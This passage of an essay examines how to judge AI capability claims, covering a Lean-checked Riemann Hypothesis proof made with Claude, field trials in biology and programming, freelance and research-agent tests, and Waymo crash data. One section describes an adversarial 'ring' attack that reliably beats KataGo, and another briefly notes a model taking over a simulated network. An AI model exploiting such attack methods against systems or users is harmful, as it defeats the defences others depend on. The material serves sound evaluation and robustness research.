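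A success can support an existence claim (the system did this once), a reliability claim (it does this at a known rate) or a generality claim (it does similar things across a class of tasks). The philosopher Anthony Kenny gave the example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bull's-eye once in his life but still lacks the ability to hit it. A player who hits it with six darts out of ten has that ability, though we still don't know whether she is good at archery.

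Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin, also philosophers, applied this tradition to AI in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). Roughly, they argue that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried" (their quotation marks). This condition excludes failures that reveal little about ability, such as when a badly written prompt leads a model to summarise a contract instead of translating it. On this account, one success is weak evidence of a capability, because reliability depends on what would happen on other attempts.

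How reliable a system must be depends on the task. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem once, after years of work, and nobody thinks he was just lucky. A long proof has many steps, and someone who gets them all right must be good at steps of that kind, even if he would fail at most other equally hard problems.

### How many attempts lie behind a success

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

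1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A system that succeeds only 1% of the time has about a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 attempts. Other combinations look like this:

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A reader who sees only the success can't tell a poor system from a good one. Suppose one system succeeds 1% of the time and another succeeds 50% of the time. If someone makes a single attempt, a success is 50 times as likely with the better system. If someone makes 300 attempts, at least one success is only about 1.05 times as likely with the better system, so seeing one hardly helps us tell which system produced it.

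The relevant *n* may also be larger than the claimant realises. If a thousand mathematicians each try a model on one problem and one of them posts a proof, *n* is a thousand, even though the mathematician who posted it made only one attempt. In October 2026 OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The success rate depends on how many problems OpenAI tried. It would be 71% for 1,000 problems and 0.7% for 100,000.

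A fixed list of problems makes failures visible. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set has 68 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Astra solved 2 of them (3%) in a run with a fixed budget, and reportedly 5 (7%) across all attempts. The higher count better reflects what Astra can solve at all, but the lower one is a better guide to what a customer would get for that budget. The headline "Astra solves Erdős problems" would be true in either case, even though Astra failed on at least 63 of them.

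Making many attempts is legitimate. If a computer can check the answers, as it often can in mathematics, a developer can let a model fail 299 times and keep the answer that works. With 300 attempts per problem, a model that succeeds 1% of the time would solve about 95% of problems, provided that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. But if the model solves half the problems 2% of the time and has no chance on the other half, its average is still 1%, and 300 attempts at each problem will solve only about half of them. Where nobody can check the answers, a 1% success rate is useless. A doctor with 300 proposed diagnoses, one of them correct, still doesn't know what is wrong with the patient.

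### The Riemann Hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers *s* greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann conjectured that all those other points have a real part of ½. If he was right, the number of primes below *x* stays close to a standard estimate, with an error that grows only slightly faster than √*x*.

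Computers have checked more than ten trillion nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function and found every one where Riemann expected it. Mathematicians don't accept this as a proof, because the Riemann hypothesis covers infinitely many zeros, and other patterns in number theory hold for every number anyone has tried but fail for some larger number.

Alpöge posted a four-page note instead of a conventional paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes the proof itself, an archive of code in the programming language Lean. The archive has 175,187 files, about 17 million lines with no comments, and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas (smaller results that help to prove larger ones). Alpöge and Claude had also drafted a prose version, but it ran past 250,000 pages and Alpöge chose not to publish it.

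The archive also contains a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and govern how primes are distributed in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19. Mathematicians often use "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" for a claim about broader families of functions, which this proof doesn't cover.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a talk by the language's creator, gives the example of proving that the square of an odd number is odd. The author tells Lean that an odd number *n* equals 2*k* + 1 for some whole number *k*, and that

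*n*² = 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1

A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and from results it has already accepted. If the author had written 2*k*² + *k* in the brackets by mistake, the kernel would reject the proof.

The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the problem Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck", because no mathematician can personally check every result. Long proofs make the problem worse. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that the way greengrocers stack oranges is the tightest possible. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* recounts that twelve referees spent four years on the proof and would say only that they were 99% sure it was correct. Hales started a project to check the proof by machine, and it finished in 2014.

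Lean can't check whether the statement at the top of a file means what its author claims. On 12 November, eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any proof described as checked in Lean. Mathematicians therefore had criteria before they saw the result. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement of 21 November, certified that the proof met all four criteria. Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics that Lean's users have built.

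| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement correct? | The proof uses Mathlib's own statement, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement and not another? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement and found an exact match |
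| Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a flaw in Lean? | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted an exported copy |

The answer to the first question is strong because neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote the statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it more than a year before work on the proof began. The fourth question matters because Lean has had bugs. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to appear in another written in a different language. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, also come with formal proofs, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

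Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran his own checks and published the details. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, he compiled every file and looked for hidden assumptions. A Lean author can add new axioms, and a proof that assumed the Riemann Hypothesis as an axiom would be worthless. Sutherland found that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker, nanoda, accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, did so in just over three. A third, lean4lean, reached a computation limit in five files but accepted them after he raised it.

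Another check tested the meaning of the formal statement. In 1984 Guy Robin proved that the Riemann Hypothesis is true exactly when every whole number *n* above 5,040 satisfies

σ(*n*) < 1.781 × *n* × ln(ln *n*)

where σ(*n*) is the sum of the numbers that divide *n*, and 1.781 is a rounded constant. For *n* = 10,080, the left side is 39,312 and the right side about 39,878. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with existing Lean code and obtained Robin's inequality as a theorem. This is reassuring because the inequality uses only division and logarithms, so a reader can more easily see that its formal version is correct.

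The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the exported proof, but Maier writes that full runs of the kernel had not finished by the next morning. Maier adds that Lean's own checker had accepted every file separately. Sutherland put the chance that something was wrong at "approximately zero". VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and collaborators have since produced a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, which has also passed several independent checkers. Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* describes a persistent critic who claimed on the day of the announcement to have found a fatal flaw, but reports that, according to the experts, everything has held up.

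### What the proof shows about Claude

The theorem is now about as secure as a mathematical result can be. But the kernel would accept the same files whoever had written them, so passing its check doesn't show that an AI system can do research at this level. Showing that requires knowing how the proof came about, and most of what people know about this comes from Alpöge's own note.

Claude had an unusually expert partner. Alpöge has a doctorate from Princeton, and when he graduated from Harvard in 2014 he told an interviewer he dreamed of solving the Riemann Hypothesis, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Mint quotes him as saying that he steered the research toward a promising approach, but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

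It isn't clear who had the central idea. The work started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an easier analogue of the hypothesis. One of Stepanov's tools has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude replaced it with a long chain of transformations. According to Maier, Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of the chain. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* instead reports that Alpöge found the chain and Claude worked out how long it had to be. Alpöge may not be able to settle the matter, because he based his account of Claude's part on a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense".

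Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a news report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes. One success shows that the two can succeed together. To find out how much depended on Claude, someone would have to give it to other number theorists, or let it work alone, on problems of similar difficulty.

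People didn't type most of the code. Alpöge says the main research began on 6 October, 45 days before the release, and writing 17 million lines in that time means more than four lines a second, day and night. The archive is therefore good evidence of a more modest capability, which is writing correct formal proofs of small results in enormous numbers. But it doesn't give a success rate, because it leaves out failed drafts.

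The number of attempts at the main problem is also unknown. HeadTopics says that the pair tried various methods in October before a breakthrough on 15 November, but those dates don't show how many times they ran Claude, what the runs cost, or how many other famous problems received similar effort and remain unsolved.

Selection bias is less of a worry for this problem than for an obscure one, because people had singled it out in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of AI safety, called it "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", according to Understanding AI. Some worry remains because a proof of any of several other famous conjectures would also have made headlines.

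Other people can check the proof again but can't repeat its discovery. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out that the announcement didn't specify which version of Claude Alpöge had used. Even if it had, a model could now look up the public proof or learn it in training. To repeat the test, researchers would need a new problem that is equally hard, and nobody knows how to measure the difficulty of an unsolved problem.

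The Riemann Hypothesis may have been closer to being proved than people thought. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician released an unfinished 900-page proof by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome who had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. His former thesis adviser, Brian Conrad of Stanford, considers it credible and without major gaps. If it is correct, Masullo had also come close to proving the hypothesis.

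The ability may not extend beyond mathematics. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. VentureBeat, reviewing ten days of results in mathematics and physics, wrote that "the threshold has clearly been crossed". Together, the results show that research with AI has become much more productive in some fields, but not that any one system can do all of that research, because they came from different companies' models working with different experts. Physicists also still dispute one of the results, a proposed quantum theory of gravity.

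### The conditions for the prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann Hypothesis. According to International Business Times, the institute considers a prize only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed since publication, and the mathematical community has generally accepted it. VentureBeat reported that the institute still listed the problem as open in late November.

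That listing isn't a verdict against the proof. Alpöge plans a proper paper but hasn't published one, so the two-year wait hasn't begun. If a journal published it in January 2027, the institute couldn't consider awarding the prize until January 2029.

Mathematicians usually use a waiting period to look for mistakes. Several kernels have accepted this proof, so they will probably use the time to work out why it works. Maier wrote in late November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end. Alpöge acknowledged presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. The institute's requirement of general acceptance allows for this objection. Lean's kernel checks only whether the steps are valid, and neither test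 measures how much of the work Claude did.

### Other claims in mathematics

On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI separately released proofs, both checked in Lean, that two classes of polynomials, VP and VNP, are different, as Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. Roughly, VP contains the polynomials that a computer can evaluate with a manageable number of additions and multiplications. VNP contains these and others that are easy to describe but may take far more steps to evaluate.

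The weak point here is the first of Buzzard's questions. Anthropic's paper, which Claude wrote, acknowledges that whether the formal statements match the informal claims "was judged only by AI readers" (quoted in VentureBeat). A small slip in a definition can make a famous theorem trivial. For example, VP and VNP both limit how fast a polynomial's degree (its highest power) can grow. If someone left that limit out of the definition of VNP, the polynomial *x* to the power 2ⁿ, which a computer can evaluate by squaring *n* times, would belong to VNP but not to VP. Lean would correctly confirm that the two classes differ, but Valiant's question would still be open. Human experts can rule out such slips by reading the definitions, which is far less work than reading the proofs.

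If the statements are right, the timing of the two releases is evidence against a single lucky run, because two companies' systems reached the same theorem. However, the companies may have built on the same earlier work.

Another of the Clay Institute's prize problems asks whether smooth solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, always exist or can break down. In September OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a version in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof passes Lean's checks, but mathematicians still debate whether it answers the original question, according to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*. On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result.

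The AGI Society noted that, by OpenAI's account, an internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and OpenAI had used Astra to formalise and verify it. The episode is therefore evidence that Astra is skilled at formalising mathematics, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found the proof. Readers could easily have missed this distinction, because OpenAI made its announcement within days of the claims that Astra had begun an "AGI era".

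An earlier claim failed because the results weren't new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". An "open" problem on his site was only one he didn't know a solution to. GPT-5 had found papers in which other mathematicians had already solved the problems, and Weil deleted his post.

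GPT-5 had still done something useful by finding papers that a specialist had missed, but Weil had presented this literature search as original mathematics. Checking the proofs in Lean would not have revealed the mistake, because the proofs in those papers could all be correct. Catching it required knowing what "open" meant on that site.

### When one success is enough

One success is enough to show that something is possible, as it was for fusion ignition in 2022. One proof is also enough to establish a theorem, provided that anyone can check it.

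A single success can also refute a claim that AI can't do something. According to Superinteressante's interview with de Moura, people asked Buzzard in April whether AI would help with his five-year project to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and he laughed. A few months later, AI did the work in 11 days.

However, the success has to match the claim. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis refutes the claim that AI could never contribute to one, but anyone who said that AI could never find one alone may still be right, because Alpöge took part. Forecasts are also harder to refute than flat denials. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) had given a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so this result alone doesn't show that the forecast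 was unreasonable.

One success may also be enough when the harm in question need happen only once. If an attack works once in a thousand attempts, an attacker who makes 3,000 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A success rate too low for a useful commercial product can therefore be dangerous, which is one reason a safety trigger may apply before anyone has measured a capability precisely. Claude Mythos Preview completely took over AISI's simulated network in three of ten attempts, which proved that it could do so but left its success rate very uncertain.

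The 95% figure assumes that the attacker can afford to fail thousands of times. Suppose that each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and a 1% chance of getting the attacker caught, which would end the attempts. The chance of succeeding before being caught is then

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01) ≈ 9%

Defenders can greatly reduce the danger by getting better at detecting failed attempts, even if each attempt remains just as likely to succeed.

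## Persistence outside curated demonstrations

Few people have Levent Alpöge's training, and few jobs produce work that a computer can check line by line. Meeting the last of the four standards, persistence, depends on whether Claude could do as well without those advantages.

Suppose a company films its AI system preparing a tax return. The company picked the return, and an employee who knows the system typed the instructions. A customer might have foreign income, which changes the task, or might describe her income badly, as an inexperienced user would. A fraudster might hide instructions to the system in an invoice. By next year, both the tax rules and the model will have changed. A system can cope with some of these changes and fail badly on others, so it helps to test separately how it handles other tasks, other users, opponents who search for failures, and the passage of time.

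Social scientists call how far a result holds for other people, settings and times its external validity. In 1957, Donald Campbell contrasted this with internal validity, which is how well an experiment shows that the treatment caused the result. It is hard to achieve both. A researcher who gives everyone the same task in the same quiet room can be confident about what caused the result, but learns less about whether the treatment would have the same effect in a busy office.

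Engineers address the same problem with NASA's technology readiness levels, which run from 1, where someone has observed the basic principles, to 9, where the system has done its job on actual missions. At level 4, components work in a laboratory. At level 6, a prototype works in conditions like those of real use, and at level 7 it works in the real environment. A level applies to one setting, so a valve that has worked for years in Earth orbit drops down the scale when engineers want to use it on Venus. In 2021 Fernando Martínez-Plumed and colleagues adapted the scale to AI by rating each technology separately at different degrees of generality. A voice assistant might be at level 9 for setting timers and much lower for open-ended conversation.

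### Novices in a biology laboratory

The best language models outperform experts on some written biology tests, including questions about what went wrong in an experiment. This has raised fears that they could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much the models help novices in a real laboratory.

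The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet. The other could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

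Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With only nine successes in total, the effect of AI is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate the group without AI achieved, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

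The partial results favour AI. In the group with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues afterwards added an analysis that pooled all five tasks, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

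The written tests had suggested a bigger benefit. But experts write those tests in technical language, and a novice may not know what to ask or how to spot a wrong answer. Four in ten of the people with AI never uploaded an image to a model. Model errors also reduced the benefit, since the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows people what to do with their hands.

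Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case, because both the models and people's skill at using them are improving. A government therefore can't be much reassured by the 5.2%, but it does have good reason not to treat a model's score on a written test as a measure of what beginners can do with it.

### Programmers on their own projects

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested people with the opposite background. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they used it, they mostly chose Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

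In a study of experienced programmers, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experienced people can therefore be wrong even about whether a tool speeds them up, so the satisfied users who often appear in product launches may be wrong about this too.

The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that an AI agent working alone could often write the core of a change correctly but left out required tests or documentation. Such work might pass a benchmark that only runs the code, but the project's maintainers would send it back.

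The trial's results apply to the AI tools of early 2025. METR (2026), which ran the trial, began a second one with 57 programmers in August 2025. AI reduced task time by 18% for the ten who had taken part before (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the 47 newcomers (15% less to 9% more).

By then, however, many programmers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI saves her two hours out of ten, or 20%. If she withholds those four tasks, the trial will show no saving. METR therefore thinks its figures probably understate the benefit, and that programmers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls the data only very weak evidence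 of how much more.

### From code to finished software

A company's records also cover people who would refuse to join a trial. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 programmers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) that each engineer completed.

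The average active programmer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that rise would have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. The gain was about 12% when a programmer first adopted AI and grew with use.

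The estimated size of the effect depends on the method. A simpler model that treats adoption as a single step gave an average gain of 42%. Two methods designed for people who adopt at different times gave 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He et al. argue that these two methods understate a gain that builds up over time.

The gain also varied with the age of the code repository. AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and that smaller gain could be due to chance. This fits the slowdown that Becker and colleagues found in mature projects.

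The extra code also doubled the load on each reviewer, and the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68% as the company relied more on automated review. Programmers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is some reassurance about quality, although reversals don't reveal code that will be hard to maintain.

A completed pull request isn't yet a product that anyone uses. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the effects of AI tools through to software releases, using data on more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It matched each programmer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Tools that complete a line of code as the programmer types raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought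 the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. The number of projects rose by 50% and releases of finished software by 30%.

The paper's summary compares the 180% with the 30%, but those figures cover different tools. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software. A fairer comparison is between 140% more commits and 30% more releases.

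Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to human bottlenecks, since people still have to review code, test it and decide when to release it. In their model, each stage of production combines the output of the stage before, *A*, with human effort, *H*. A simplified version that gives the two equal weight is

output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 reflects their estimate that neither input is a good substitute for the other. Suppose *A* and *H* both start at 1. If AI raises *A* to 2.4 and human effort stays the same, output rises by only 23%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by 26%. A model could therefore improve enormously while a company's output hardly changed, until the company sped up the later stages.

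Released software may still go unused. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces and found that more new apps had appeared overall since mid-2025, but that total use of apps in their first three months had not increased. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them.

### Whole projects without human help

Programmers who use AI can discard its bad suggestions. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents with nobody filtering their work. It used 240 projects, most of them jobs that freelancers had already done for clients, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agents received the same instructions and files, and human assessors judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the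 professional's.

The best agent of October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Other researchers had found that year's models close to human level on shorter tasks that many occupations share, such as writing and searching the web. Part of the difference is that a freelance project succeeds only if the client can use the finished work, and an attractive architectural drawing is of little use if it includes a staircase that leads nowhere.

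Mazeika and colleagues left out freelance projects that required talking to a client, which probably made the test easier for AI. They also left out work that was hard to assess in a web browser, such as back-end web programming, and this may have excluded some of what AI does best. The 2.5% figure is also a year old and shouldn't be used to describe current agents.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, a harder kind of work. They obtained the research questions behind two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. An agent running the model had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing for a conference.

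The agent did all the programming without help, but the researchers gave its two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. In both runs it dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. The AI reviewers it consulted identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness, nearly all the same failures appeared.

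The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Blind review would avoid this bias but is unreliable in other ways. NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same papers, and the results suggest that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. There were also only two attempts. Both failed, but by the method used earlier for cyberattacks, this can't rule out a success rate as high as 84%. The records of how the agents failed are therefore more informative than the count, because they show the same errors of judgement across different questions and models.

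### Opponents who search for failures

A system that does well on ordinary tasks may still fail when someone looks for its weaknesses. KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go, is much stronger than the best human players. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) reports that their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

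The attacking program did not play Go well in general. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then gradually surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't respond to the danger until it was too late to save the stones. The trick also worked against other top Go programs, and it was simple enough that a strong amateur could learn it and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others: training KataGo against a series of new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some of the defences worked against known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, winning roughly eight or nine games in ten. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring.

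KataGo is superhuman at Go against people who play normally, but not against people who know the trick for beating it. Whether this matters depends on the use. A student who wants advice on her moves can rely on its strength in normal play. A bank that uses AI to detect fraud needs a system that also holds up against people who know its weaknesses, because criminals choose the cases it faces and will repeat whatever works.

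Nobody can test every attack, so a claim that a system resists attack should state who attacked it, for how long and with what access. A week of failed attempts by people who could only type questions is weaker evidence than a year of failed attempts by specialists who could train programs to attack the system. KataGo, for example, had beaten strong Go players for years before anyone found the ring attack.

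### Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo's driverless taxis provide better evidence of persistence than most AI systems. Passengers choose the journeys within Waymo's service areas, and Waymo doesn't control what other road users do. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, compared the taxis' crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. They found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or worse, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

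The comparison depends on how accurate the human crash rates are. People often don't report minor crashes to the police, whereas Waymo has to report its crashes to a federal regulator. The researchers therefore raised the human rates for injury crashes, using an estimate of how many go unreported. Insurance claims offer a partial check, since they don't depend on police reports. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers.

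Waymo chooses its cities, and the 56.7 million miles include little snow and few motorways. Remote staff can also advise a car that gets stuck. Rare situations can still cause errors after millions of miles. In late 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars in Austin had driven past school buses stopped to let children on or off.

The mileage is also too small to compare deaths. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for American drivers. If deaths happen at random at a rate *r*, the chance of none in *m* miles is *e*^(−*rm*). For a car as dangerous as a human driver, that chance falls to 5% at

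*m* = 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A company's cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death before it could be 95% confident that they kill people less often than human drivers do. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that, in the places and conditions where Waymo operated, its cars had far fewer crashes that injured people than human drivers did. On NASA's technology readiness scale, the cars had reached level 9 for those conditions but a lower level for a snowstorm in Minnesota.

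### What a failure in the field means

A developer could object that these studies don't measure what AI can do. Their results also depend on whether people use the AI, how well they use it and whether their organisation can make use of the output. Suppose 80% of people consult a model, 70% of those ask a clear enough question, the model then answers correctly 95% of the time, and 60% of people with a correct answer carry it out properly. The share who succeed with its help is

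0.8 × 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.6 ≈ 32%

A perfect model would raise this only to 34%. The low figure tells us mostly about the people and the organisation.

The objection is right about some claims. The trial by Hong and colleagues doesn't show that models lack knowledge of laboratory work, because participants may have failed to draw it out. But if someone claims that AI lets novices do such work, then the novices' difficulties are part of what the claim is about. "Can do" and "does in use" are different claims, and each needs its own evidence:

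| Claim | Suitable test | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do the task | Tasks chosen by outsiders, with a skilled operator and a good harness | Repeated failure after serious efforts to get the best from it |
| It can do the task alone | Whole projects, judged by people who know the work | Work that a client or expert would reject |
| It helps a given group of people to do the task | A randomised trial with those people | No gain, in a trial large enough to detect one |
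| It increases what organisations produce | Finished output, such as releases or patients treated | No increase after they have had time to adapt |
| It works when people try to make it fail | Skilled attackers with time and access | An attack that works reliably |

Successes in the field can mislead in the same way. The company that He and colleagues studied set no limits on its programmers' use of AI and changed how it reviewed code, so another company that bought the same model might gain much less.

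Developers may also blame every disappointing result on the users. If any failure can be explained this way, no result can count against the claim. A developer can avoid this by stating beforehand who should be able to use the system and with how much training. If people with that training then fail in a large enough trial, the developer has to withdraw or narrow the claim.

### Evidence that arrives late

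Field studies take so long that they usually describe models that developers have already replaced:

| Study | AI tested | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, February to June 2025 | July 2025 |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Leading agents of 2025 | October 2025 |
| Hong and colleagues | Models available from June to August 2025 | February 2026 |
| He and colleagues | Coding tools in use up to April 2026 | July 2026 |
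| Kirgis and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 |

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out six months later, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The 19% slowdown was measured with tools that few programmers still use, so it may not apply to programmers today. But newer models may not have solved the problem, because some of the obstacles, such as slow code review, have little to do with the model.

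Researchers can shorten the delay by preparing the study in advance and repeating it with each new model. This works well for Kirgis and colleagues' method, since researchers write new papers all the time. The team plans to test Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. In trials with people, some participants should use the new model and others the old one. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether results improved because the model was better or because people had learned to use AI. The need for this comparison is another reason for developers to keep old models available.

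Existing field data can also help interpret a new model's benchmark scores. Suppose that for each of the last five models, a ten-point rise on a programming benchmark came with about 3% more finished software. A company could then make a reasonable forecast for the sixth, though the pattern might not hold if the new model could also review code, removing a bottleneck.

Waymo changes its software too, so its 56.7 million miles cover a series of versions, each of which Waymo tested before putting it on the road. Passengers trust a new version partly because the earlier ones did well and the company tests each change in a similar way. Developers of language models could build a comparable record by publishing how each version performs in use, including versions that do worse than the one before.

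## Thresholds that developers set and judge themselves

Developers can't always wait to see how a model performs in use. If a model can break into well-protected computers, the first evidence from real use might be a serious attack. Developers therefore set safety triggers, which are capability levels at which they must add safeguards or stop work, and they usually judge for themselves whether a model has reached one.

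Scientists treat a threshold as uncrossed until someone shows that a system has crossed it. A safety trigger can reverse that burden of proof, so a developer may have to assume that a system has crossed the threshold until the evidence rules that out.

### When to act without proof

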